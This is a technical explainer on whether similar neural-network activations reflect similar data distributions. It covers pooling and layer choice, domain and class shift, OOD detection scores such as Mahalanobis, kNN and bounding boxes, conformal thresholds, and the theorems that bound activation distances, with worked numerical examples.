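# Does similarity of neural activations reflect similarity of data distributions?

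## Activations, data domains and what similarity means

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before and produces a new list of numbers. The list that a chosen layer produces for one input is that input's activation, also called its features or its representation. Machine-learning engineers often treat a short distance between two activations as a sign that the inputs came from similar data. They rely on this to sort unlabelled text by subject, to pick training examples that resemble a small sample, and to detect inputs unlike the data they planned for. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) stated as their "operating hypothesis" that the activations of familiar examples lie closer to one another than the activations of unfamiliar examples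 do.

Suppose a language model processes every document in an archive of news articles, legal opinions and recipes. Even if documents of the same kind have similar activations, a new document with activations similar to those of the news articles may not be news.

### From an input to one vector

An activation with $d$ numbers is a vector, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. This vector is easy to get from an image classifier because each image yields one per layer. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) takes it from the penultimate layer, just before the layer that picks a label. The vector for each image has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2, two standard image networks.

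Text takes more work. A language model cuts a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a vector for every token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the activations of an input $x$ with $T$ tokens at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell^{1:T}(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times T},$$

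a table with one column per token. A recipe of 300 tokens therefore has 300 vectors at each layer, and the number of layers runs from about 30 in some models to 80 or more in others. Somebody has to choose a layer and then reduce the columns to a single vector, a step that researchers call pooling.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes the usual ways to reduce a passage's token vectors to one vector. One is to keep only the last token's vector, which can summarize the passage in a left-to-right model because it draws on every token before it. Another is to average the vectors, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_\ell^t(x)$, which gives every token equal weight and dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. A third is to keep the largest value in each coordinate, which preserves such a signal but also any outliers. Uppaal and colleagues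 used the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence, which works in their model, RoBERTa, because each token's vector draws on the whole sentence.

The choice of pooling rule changes results. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three language models by training a simple classifier on the pooled vectors to detect properties such as an academic tone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the last token averaged 0.764 and the best rule 0.780. The gap was larger, between 0.042 and 0.113, on properties of medium difficulty. A pilot experiment in *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, last-token activations clustered by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by topic, so a question on contract law and one on cooking could have similar activations because the model answers "B" to both.

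The choice of layer also matters. In nearly every task that *Layer by Layer* (2025) covers, some intermediate layer gave more useful vectors than the final one, with average gains from 2% to 16%. So "the activation of this recipe" means the vector that one model produces at one layer under one pooling rule, and a finding about one such vector may not hold for another.

### Distributions, domains and kinds of shift

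A data distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. We can observe only samples from it, such as the articles a newspaper printed. Two distributions are similar when they assign similar probabilities to the same inputs, as the distributions of articles in two national newspapers roughly do. A domain is a source or kind of data with its own distribution.

That definition does not specify what counts as a kind, and researchers who work on text have not agreed on an answer. *Defining Boundaries* (2024), on machine translation, notes that a domain has been defined both as a corpus from a specific source and as a combination of provenance, topic and genre. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that "medical text" covers both research papers and conversations between doctors and patients, which have little in common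 as writing.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) responded by labelling each web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A recipe, for example, gets the topic "Food & Dining" and the format "Tutorial". The two labels are almost independent. Their normalised mutual information was about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (one label gives no information about the other) to 1 (one label determines the other). The paper then grouped pages by the vectors a small text model produced for them, and the groups matched topic (0.46) much better than format (0.13). If that holds for the archive, a news report on a court ruling may well be closer to the legal opinions than to the football results from the same newspaper. Whether that is a mistake depends on what one means by domain.

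Detection methods store or summarise the activations of chosen examples, called the reference set, as a baseline. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that the reference set represents, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An input can therefore be OOD even if the model was trained on similar text, as Saghir (2026) explains in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. For example, a news desk's filter should treat a recipe as OOD even though the underlying language model was almost certainly trained on many recipes.

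Data can differ from the reference in two ways. The first is domain shift, a change in the source, style or recording conditions of the data. Many papers call it covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, radio transcripts of political and sports news would be a domain shift for a classifier trained on printed political and sports news. Ponde and colleagues studied a visual example, the shift between photographs of Indian and Turkish roads.

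Class shift, which papers often call semantic shift, occurs when new data contains categories that the reference set lacks, as when the same newspaper starts a chess column. Uppaal and colleagues built both situations from real text. For the first, they used film reviews from two collections with the same positive and negative labels. For class shift, they split a single news collection, keeping some categories as the reference and treating the rest as OOD.

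Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag domain-shifted inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) follows a common convention and counts them as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still label them correctly. Under that convention, flagging the radio transcripts is an error, even though it is the right result for someone who wants to know whether the data source has changed.

Near OOD data closely resemble the reference data, while far OOD data hardly resemble them at all. With news as the reference, legal opinions are nearer than recipes. Papers use the terms differently. In *COOkeD*, near OOD means a class shift alone and far OOD adds a domain shift, whereas *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies near and far to both kinds of shift. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025)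 adds that the two kinds can be entangled in one dataset. The two are entangled in the archive, where recipes differ from news in both subject and style.

### Three claims that papers run together

The question here concerns one fixed network that processes different data. A separate literature compares how two networks, or two layers, represent the same data. Ponde and colleagues name SVCCA and CKA as examples of its tools and distinguish their own question from it. With the network fixed, "similar activations reflect similar data" can mean any of the following.

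(a) Two similar distributions of inputs yield similar distributions of activations. For example, if two newspapers print similar articles, the activations for those articles should occupy much the same region of activation space. This is trivially true when the two input distributions are identical, because the network applies the same function to both. When they are only similar, the claim requires a mathematical guarantee that the network does not turn small differences between inputs into large differences between activations.

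(b) Nearby activations imply similar source distributions. This is the converse of (a) and does not follow from it. A network that outputs zero for every document satisfies (a), but its activations contain no information about a document's source. The plots of separate clusters in many papers are evidence on (b), since they show that activations from different sources occupy different regions. *MADS* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, more activation patterns are shared within code, mathematics, law, medicine and history than across them.

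Ponde and colleagues divided the distance between two groups of sentences by the typical distance within a group, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. In the language model GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.406 for computer science against Shakespeare and 1.012 for hateful against non-hateful tweets. The second ratio is hard to interpret because all the tweets came from one platform during one election, so the overlap may reflect the similarity of the two groups of text as much as any failure of the network.

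(c) We can judge whether an input came from a reference distribution by how far its activation is from those of a reference set. Most detectors depend on this claim, which is stronger than the other two because it concerns a single document. Aharoni and Goldberg grouped 10,000 sentences from five sources by their averaged activations, and close to 88% of the sentences landed in a group dominated by their own source. The exceptions included a film subtitle about a "high priest of the boars", which was grouped with the Koran, and a line about viruses from European Union legislation, which was grouped with the medical documents. The misplaced sentences were short, averaging about 11.6 words against 20.5 in the whole collection.

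Those placements are hard to call wrong, since the legislative sentence does read like medicine. A document's source is a fact about its history, which its text may not reveal. A judgment on food labelling can quote a recipe word for word, and no measurement on the quoted words alone could tell whether they came from the court or the cookbook. The opposite error also occurs, as when a news story written in verse lies far from other news even though it came from the newspaper. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an input can be rare under the reference distribution without any shift having occurred, and that a distance measures only whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. A change of source is easier to detect in large batches, since a thousand documents together can show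 a change that none of them shows alone.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, here a distance from the reference set, and a higher score should mean "more likely OOD". Take news as the reference and suppose that five new documents of each kind get these invented scores:

| Documents | Scores |
|---|---|
| News articles (ID) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 3.6 |
| Recipes (OOD) | 2.1, 2.8, 3.9, 4.4, 5.0 |
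| Legal opinions (OOD) | 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting as one half. Five recipes and five articles make 25 pairs. The recipe that scores 2.1 is higher than three articles, the one that scores 2.8 is higher than four, and the other three recipes are higher than all five. The recipe therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 22/25 = 0.88, whereas random scores would give 0.5 on average.

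FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. These errors are called false positives because the convention treats ID as the positive class. With only five articles, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 3.6. Two recipes fall below that threshold, so FPR95 is 40%. Without the one outlying article at 3.6, the threshold would drop to 2.3 and FPR95 to 20%.

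That sensitivity to a few odd ID inputs is why AUROC and FPR95 can give different results for the same detector. In a test by Uppaal and colleagues with newsgroup posts as ID and sentences from film reviews as OOD, an earlier nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.935, which looks strong, but an FPR95 of 71.3%, which would make it useless as a filter at that threshold.

The legal opinions score higher than the articles in only 8 of 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.32, and the threshold accepts all five as news, so FPR95 is 100%. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, with the detector usually rating legal opinions as more typical of news than the news articles. This can happen when the OOD documents cluster tightly near the centre of a widely spread reference set. The scores are still informative, since a rule that flags everything between 1.2 and 1.7 would catch all five opinions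 and wrongly flag only one article. But finding that rule requires labelled legal opinions, which a detector with only its reference set does not have.

Claims (b) and (c) rely on the distance between activations, and researchers disagree about how reliable it is. One view is that this distance tracks the similarity of distributions. Its supporters can cite Uppaal and colleagues, who used a pretrained model to detect changes of domain almost without error. A second view is that activations keep only the information that training rewarded. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and distance barely distinguished dogs from the training images, with an AUROC of 0.537. A third view is that activations contain the information but distance doesn't capture it. Saghir tested a classifier trained with labels and a distance on hateful tweets, using the same nine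 measurements of a language model's activations for both, and got an AUROC of 0.644 from the classifier and 0.444 from the distance.

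## How activation clusters are used to estimate domains and flag unfamiliar inputs

The three views disagree about distances produced by the same general procedure. An engineer chooses a layer, records the reference set's activations there, rescales or compresses them, and groups them into clusters. The engineer then scores each new input against the clusters and compares the score with a threshold. The engineer's choices at each step determine which inputs count as close.

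### Preparing the reference activations

Most detectors use a layer near the output. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) justify this choice by assuming that values at those layers are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. They kept only training images that the network classified correctly in the reference set, because their detector then missed fewer novel inputs. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) also set aside part of the ID data to choose the threshold later.

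Many methods then divide each activation $h$ by its length, $z = h / \lVert h \rVert_2$, which keeps its direction and discards its size. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that this step lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points in their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their network, ID images had longer activations than OOD images, so two ID activations could lie far apart just because both were long. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that this pattern does not hold for every network. In several networks, images with short activations were judged familiar regardless of what they showed, which helps explain why detectors often accept plain black images.

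The engineer may also reduce the number of dimensions, since Euclidean distance separates near points from far ones less well when there are very many. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the reference activations vary most. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write the operation as

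$$\hat h = P P^\top (h - \mu) + \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and the columns of $P$ are the directions to keep. Aharoni and Goldberg grouped their sentences with and without PCA. With five clusters, PCA raised the share of sentences that landed in a group dominated by their own source from 38% to 70% for the language model GPT-2. For BERT, the model behind the 88% given earlier, the share was already 86% without PCA. PCA ranks directions by variance, however, and a direction with little variance may be the one that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

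### From clusters to domains

The simplest clustering method is k-means. It starts with $K$ provisional centres, called centroids, and assigns every activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each pass lowers, or at least does not raise, the total

$$\sum_i \min_{j} \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert_2^2,$$

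where $\mu_j$ is the centroid of cluster $j$. The result can depend on the starting centres, so Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, ran the method from ten random starts. Assignment is hard, meaning that a document belongs wholly to one cluster.

A Gaussian mixture model makes soft assignments instead. It describes the activations as draws from $K$ bell-shaped distributions, each with its own mean $\mu_j$, covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ and share of the data $\pi_j$. The covariance matrix records how widely the cluster spreads in each direction and how its coordinates vary together. Once the model has been fitted, the probability that activation $z$ belongs to cluster $j$ is

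$$r_j(z) = \frac{\pi_j\, \mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l\, \mathcal N(z;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)}.$$

Suppose activations have a single coordinate, and news and legal opinions form equally large clusters centred at 0 and 4, both with variance 1. A document at 1.8 is nearer to the news centroid, so k-means assigns it entirely to news. The mixture model gives it a 0.69 probability of belonging to the news cluster and 0.31 of belonging to the legal one. That split may suit a report on a court ruling. Aharoni and Goldberg chose a mixture model because a sentence can draw on several domains.

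Neither method names its clusters. To turn clusters into domain labels, somebody has to find out where at least some of the documents came from and give each cluster the name of its most common domain. Several clusters may get the same name. Cluster purity is the share of documents that this majority vote labels correctly:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max_d\, n_{jd},$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_{jd}$ is the number from domain $d$ in cluster $j$. Here is an invented result for 300 documents:

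| Cluster | News | Legal opinions | Recipes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 0 | News |
| 2 | 10 | 75 | 5 | Legal opinions |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 95 | Recipes |

Purity is $(90 + 75 + 95)/300 = 0.87$. The engineer can also use the same counts to estimate the probability of each domain instead of naming just one. A new document in cluster 1 has an estimated chance of $90/110 = 0.82$ of being news, if new documents arrive in the same proportions as the labelled ones. With soft assignment, the engineer averages these shares over the clusters, weighted by $r_j(z)$.

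High purity does not show which property of the data produced the clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small image classifier on cats and dogs after adding a red patch to most cat pictures and a blue patch to most dog pictures. They clustered the activations at four layers and grouped images that fell in the same sequence of clusters. Purity by animal was 0.96, but it fell to 0.54, barely above chance, when they randomised the patch colours. Of the 4,578 images in one group, 4,526 showed dogs and 4,576 had a blue patch, so the network had grouped images by patch colour. Similarly, an archive in which every legal opinion carries the same page header could produce equally pure clusters because of the header.

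Researchers often judge clusters from a two-dimensional plot instead. For example, *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) plots a language model's activations for exam questions and finds separate clusters for different subjects across successive layers. Unlike purity, such a plot doesn't provide an error count.

A clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the engineer requests, even if the data have no such structure. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) split each class into two clusters to find training examples that an attacker had planted. They needed a further test because k-means makes two clusters whether or not any planted examples exist.

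### Centroid and Mahalanobis distance

The most direct anomaly score is the distance to the nearest centroid,

$$s(z) = \min_j \lVert z - \mu_j \rVert_2.$$

It treats every cluster as a ball of the same size, so a step of a given length counts equally in any direction and from any cluster. Real clusters are often much longer in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis distance as a detection score for neural networks to take account of this. They used one cluster per labelled class and computed

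$$s(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a step count for more in directions where the reference data vary little. (The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order.)

Take a cluster centred at (0, 0) with variance 4 along the first coordinate, variance 0.04 along the second, and no correlation between them. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.2. Point A lies at (3, 0) and point B at (0, 1). Their Euclidean distances from the centre are 3 and 1, so A looks stranger. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

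$$\frac{3^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.04} = 2.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{1^2}{0.04} = 25,$$

so B looks far stranger. A is only 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, whereas B is 5 standard deviations away in a direction where the reference data hardly move. If the data are Gaussian, the Mahalanobis ranking is the sensible one, since points like A are common and points like B almost never occur. But if the second coordinate records something trivial, such as a document's punctuation, B may be an ordinary news article with odd commas.

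Sehwag and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. The directions with the most variance dominated Euclidean distance but did least to separate the two sets. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it can discard the ones that separate the data. In the example, the first coordinate holds 99% of the variance, so keeping only 99% drops the second coordinate and moves B to the exact centre of the cluster.

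Lee and colleagues' formula has no class index on $\Sigma$ because all classes share one covariance matrix. A covariance matrix for activations with 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own. The score therefore assumes that all classes are Gaussian and have the same shape.

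Lee and colleagues defended the Gaussian assumption by pointing out that if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given an activation has the same form as the output of an ordinary classifier's final layer. But the probabilities can also have that form when the classes are not Gaussian, and the paper said only that the activations "might" be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also showed that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the original classifier. This is good evidence that the class means are well separated, but weaker evidence about the shape of each class's distribution.

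Later tests contradicted the assumption. Sun and colleagues applied a standard statistical test and rejected normality for every class. Müller and Hein found that activation lengths in SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier, varied far more than Gaussian classes would allow, and that its classes differed in shape. With the Mahalanobis score, SwinV2-B wrongly accepted 58.2% of the images in one OOD collection at the 95% setting, while a less accurate classifier whose activations were closer to the assumptions accepted 31.3%. Dividing activations by their length made the class shapes in SwinV2-B more similar, and it consistently improved detection with the Mahalanobis score across 44 ImageNet models.

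Sehwag and colleagues adapted the score to data without class labels. They ran k-means and gave each cluster its own mean and covariance matrix, although they used a single cluster in their main experiments.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoided describing the shape of the reference data at all. They stored the normalised activations of all the training examples and scored a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest one:

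$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

With $k = 10$, a document counts as familiar if at least ten reference documents lie close by. The distance to the tenth neighbour can be used to estimate density because it is small where reference activations are crowded and large where they are sparse. This method does not require the activations to form clusters, Gaussian or otherwise. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on this distance matches the best possible decision rule, but the proof assumes that unfamiliar data are spread evenly over the regions where familiar data are rare. Legal opinions concentrated in a small part of the news region would violate that assumption.

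On ImageNet, with a standard classifier, kNN distance had an average AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.555 for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score. Some of that gap probably came from normalisation, which is part of the kNN method but not of the original Mahalanobis method. When Müller and Hein normalised activations for both, the Mahalanobis score did better than kNN distance. So the 2022 result is poor evidence that the Gaussian description caused the Mahalanobis score's lower AUROC. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found more generally that the best score changes with the geometry of a network's activations. They could predict a short list of competitive scores for a new network from eight measurements of that geometry, without any OOD data.

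The kNN score requires storing the reference activations and searching them for every input, but a sample of them may be enough. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet activations, reduced $k$ in proportion from 1,000 to 10, and got nearly the same results.

### Bounding boxes

Henzinger and colleagues proposed a summary that needs less computation. They ran k-means on the activations within each class and drew a box around each cluster, bounded by the lowest and highest value of every coordinate. In their small example, five inputs of one class give a two-neuron layer the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The detector accepts the network's prediction for a new input if the activation lies inside any box for the predicted class. To monitor several layers, Henzinger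 and colleagues built boxes for each layer and required the input to pass at all of them.

A box is stored as two numbers per coordinate, regardless of how many examples it was built from, and it never rejects any of those examples. But one odd reference example can stretch a side a long way, and the box includes corners that no reference example came near. For example, if two neurons always rise and fall together in the reference examples, the box still accepts an input with one high and the other low. Henzinger and colleagues tried shapes with diagonal sides, which can exclude such corners. In one test, these took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes, and boxes at four layers detected more novel inputs with fewer false alarms.

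Suppose that 1,000 reference points follow the Gaussian cluster of the earlier example, and that a box around most of them runs from −5 to 5 on the first coordinate and from −0.5 to 0.5 on the second. The scores for A and B are then:

| Score | A at (3, 0) | B at (0, 1) | Stranger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | 3 | 1 | A |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.25 | 25 | B |
| Distance to 10th neighbour (approximate) | 0.16 | 0.7 | B |
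| Distance outside the box | 0 | 0.5 | B |

The original box test only accepts or rejects inputs, so it cannot rank them. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) turned it into a graded score and extended it to the convolutional layers of image networks. Each channel in such a layer responds to one visual pattern at every position in the image. Boxes around all these responses would be enormous and sensitive to an object moving sideways, so they recorded three numbers per channel: the share of positions where the response is positive, the lowest response and the highest. They also included the activation at the penultimate layer and normalised everything except the shares, which already lie between 0 and 1.

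They also clustered the examples within each class using only the shares of positive responses, which keeps the number of dimensions manageable, but built the boxes using all the recorded variables. They replaced k-means with a method that repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest distance between their farthest members, because this produces compact clusters and therefore tight boxes. By default, the number of clusters in a class is the square root of its number of examples, or about 70 for a class of 5,000 images.

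For an input $x$ and a class $c$, one version of the score counts the variables that fall outside their limits:

$$\text{EC}(x,c) = \min_{j \in C_c} \sum_i \mathbf 1\big[\phi_i(x) \notin [L_{ji}, U_{ji}]\big],$$

where $C_c$ is the set of clusters in class $c$, $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th recorded variable, and $L_{ji}$ and $U_{ji}$ are its limits in cluster $j$. The minimum selects the box that fits best. A second version adds up how far each variable falls outside. Because the network may be unsure of the class, Yahiaoui and colleagues also averaged the score over all classes, weighted by the network's own probabilities. If an image is 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog, and it breaks 2 limits of the best cat box and 12 of the best dog box, the result is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 12 = 6$.

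On ImageNet with far OOD images, the count for the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.902 for kNN distance and 0.743 for the original Mahalanobis score. Averaging the count over classes raised the AUROC to 0.951. With near OOD images, the averaged count had an AUROC of 0.786, which was higher than the distance-based methods but lower than a method that does not use distance (0.814). The improvement from averaging is only indirect evidence about activation distance, because the average also uses the class probabilities. These reflect the classifier's uncertainty, which can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs without any boxes.

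### Why an unknown domain needs a threshold

Assigning an input to the nearest cluster always produces an answer, however far away that cluster is, just as a classifier always outputs one of the classes it was trained on. Soft assignment has the same problem because its probabilities are split among the existing clusters and must add up to 1. In the one-coordinate example, with news at 0 and legal opinions at 4, a recipe might land at −20. It is 20 standard deviations from the news centroid and 24 from the legal one, so it fits both clusters very poorly. The mixture still assigns it to news with a probability that differs from 1 by about $10^{-38}$, because that probability depends only on how well news fits relative to legal opinions.

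The engineer needs a separate rule to answer "none of these", which rejects an input when its anomaly score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of ID examples, as in FPR95. It should be set using held-out ID examples because the reference examples' scores are too low. Each reference example is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero and lies inside a box it was used to build.

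*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an exact rule, which comes from a method called conformal prediction. To reject at most a share $\alpha$ of ID inputs, sort the $N$ held-out scores from low to high and set $\tau$ to the score in position

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil,$$

rounding up to a whole number. With 99 held-out news articles and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th lowest score. A new article then exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution, as long as it is exchangeable with the held-out ones. Roughly, this means that it comes from the same source under the same conditions. If the newspaper changes its style next year, the guarantee lapses.

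The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. With 99 held-out articles, the true rate for a given threshold typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a more cautious rule that accounts for the size of the held-out set. It keeps the false-alarm rate of the threshold in use below the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

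No such guarantee limits how many OOD inputs get through, because the threshold depends only on ID data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) makes this point about its detector. In its simulations with a 5% target, the detector wrongly excluded 4.9% to 5.2% of ID points, as the theory predicts. It also excluded most points outside the permitted region, but the guarantee does not cover those points. If legal opinions lie among the news articles, as in the earlier scoring example, all of them can get through.

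The score can be used to reject a document as unfamiliar, but not to identify what kind of document it is. If an engineer reads the rejected documents and finds that many are chess columns, they can use Lee and colleagues' method to add chess as a new class without retraining the network. They compute the mean activation of the chess columns and update the shared covariance matrix, after which chess columns have their own cluster.

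## The case that similar data produce similar activations

Two theorems support claim (a), that similar distributions of inputs yield similar distributions of activations. The evidence for claim (b) comes from experiments in which several groups of researchers clustered activations without domain labels and found that the clusters largely matched the domains.

### What the mathematics guarantees

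Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions of inputs, such as the articles in two newspapers, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities they give to an input $x$. An f-divergence measures how much they differ by looking at the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$D_f(P,Q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. (Inputs with $q(x)=0$ need a separate term.) Choosing $f(t) = t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Choosing $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

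Now pass both sets of articles through a fixed network $\varphi$, and write $\varphi(P)$ and $\varphi(Q)$ for the resulting distributions of activations. The data processing inequality, for which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a complete proof, is

$$D_f(\varphi(P),\varphi(Q)) \le D_f(P,Q).$$

The probability ratio at an activation $z$ is the average of the ratios at the inputs that produce $z$, weighted by $q(x)$. Because $f$ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, so $z$ contributes no more to the divergence than those inputs do together. Summing over all activations proves the inequality.

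Suppose one newspaper prints 50% politics, 30% sport and 20% weather, and another prints 10%, 30% and 60%. If only these categories matter, the total variation distance between them is $\tfrac12(0.4+0+0.4)=0.4$. A network that gives politics and sport the same activation, and weather a different one, keeps the distance at 0.4. But a network that gives politics and weather the same activation reduces it to zero, because 70% of each newspaper's articles then produce that activation.

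The inequality also covers detectors that work on activations, since a detector is a function of the activation. If the total variation between two sources is 0.05, no such detector can flag documents from one source more than five percentage points more often than documents from the other. The inequality also implies that if two activation distributions really differ, the data distributions differ too, although different data distributions can produce the same activation distribution.

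F-divergences are limited because they ignore how similar two different inputs are. If we brighten every pixel in a collection of photographs very slightly, and no brightened photograph exactly matches an original, the total variation between the two collections is 1, the maximum. The inequality then allows their activations to be completely different. The same is true of two newspapers that cover the same events in different words.

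The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by taking the distance between inputs into account. Pair each input from $P$ with one from $Q$, in proportion to their probabilities, and choose the pairing with the smallest average distance. In its simplest version, the Wasserstein distance is that average:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

A network is $L$-Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $L$, so that $\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\rVert \le L\lVert x-y\rVert$ for every pair. For such a network,

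$$W(\varphi(P),\varphi(Q)) \le L\,W(P,Q).$$

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives a short proof. It pairs the inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, then sends both members of each pair through the network. The average distance grows by a factor of at most $L$, and the best pairing of the activations has an average no larger than this one. By this measure, the brightened photographs are close to the originals, and their activations can be at most $L$ times as far apart.

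The guarantee is weaker when $L$ is larger, and $L$ may be very large. Stretching compounds from layer to layer, so if each of 12 layers can double a distance, the bound for the whole network is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. Language models are harder still because no finite $L$ covers all inputs to self-attention, the step that mixes information between tokens. In practice, normalisation layers limit the size of the token vectors, and Castin and colleagues proved that under such a limit the constant for one self-attention layer grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Going from 25 tokens to 100 can therefore double the worst case. On real passages of up to 100 tokens, they found growth closer to $n^{1/4}$ in BERT, which is a factor of about 1.4 from 25 tokens to 100. In pretrained GPT-2 the growth could be faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer passages also had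 larger token vectors.

Even if $L$ is small, the Lipschitz bound doesn't explain why two photographs of different cats might have similar activations. The bound starts from a distance between raw inputs, such as pixel values, and the photographs differ in almost every pixel. Both theorems also describe whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance can be small even if a few documents move a long way, and an engineer can't use either theorem to identify which source a single new document came from.

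Both theorems set only upper limits, so they prove (a) but not (b). Proving (b) would also require a lower limit, such as a guarantee that the network never shrinks a distance by more than a known factor. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and different inputs can share an activation, so whether (b) holds for real networks and real data is an empirical question.

### Domains that emerge without labels

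Aharoni and Goldberg expected similar data to produce similar activations in language models because these models learn by predicting words from their context, and texts from similar domains have similar contexts. For example, a missing word is more likely to be "dose" in a drug leaflet than in a software manual, so a model that represents the domain can predict better.

Their five sources were film subtitles, documents of the European Medicines Agency, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and related files, with 2,000 English sentences from each. They reduced the averaged final-layer activations to 50 dimensions with PCA and tried 5, 10 and 15 clusters, with these purities:

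| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2 | 70.3% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| word2vec | 53.7% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| LDA | 24.3% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Random assignment | 15.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |

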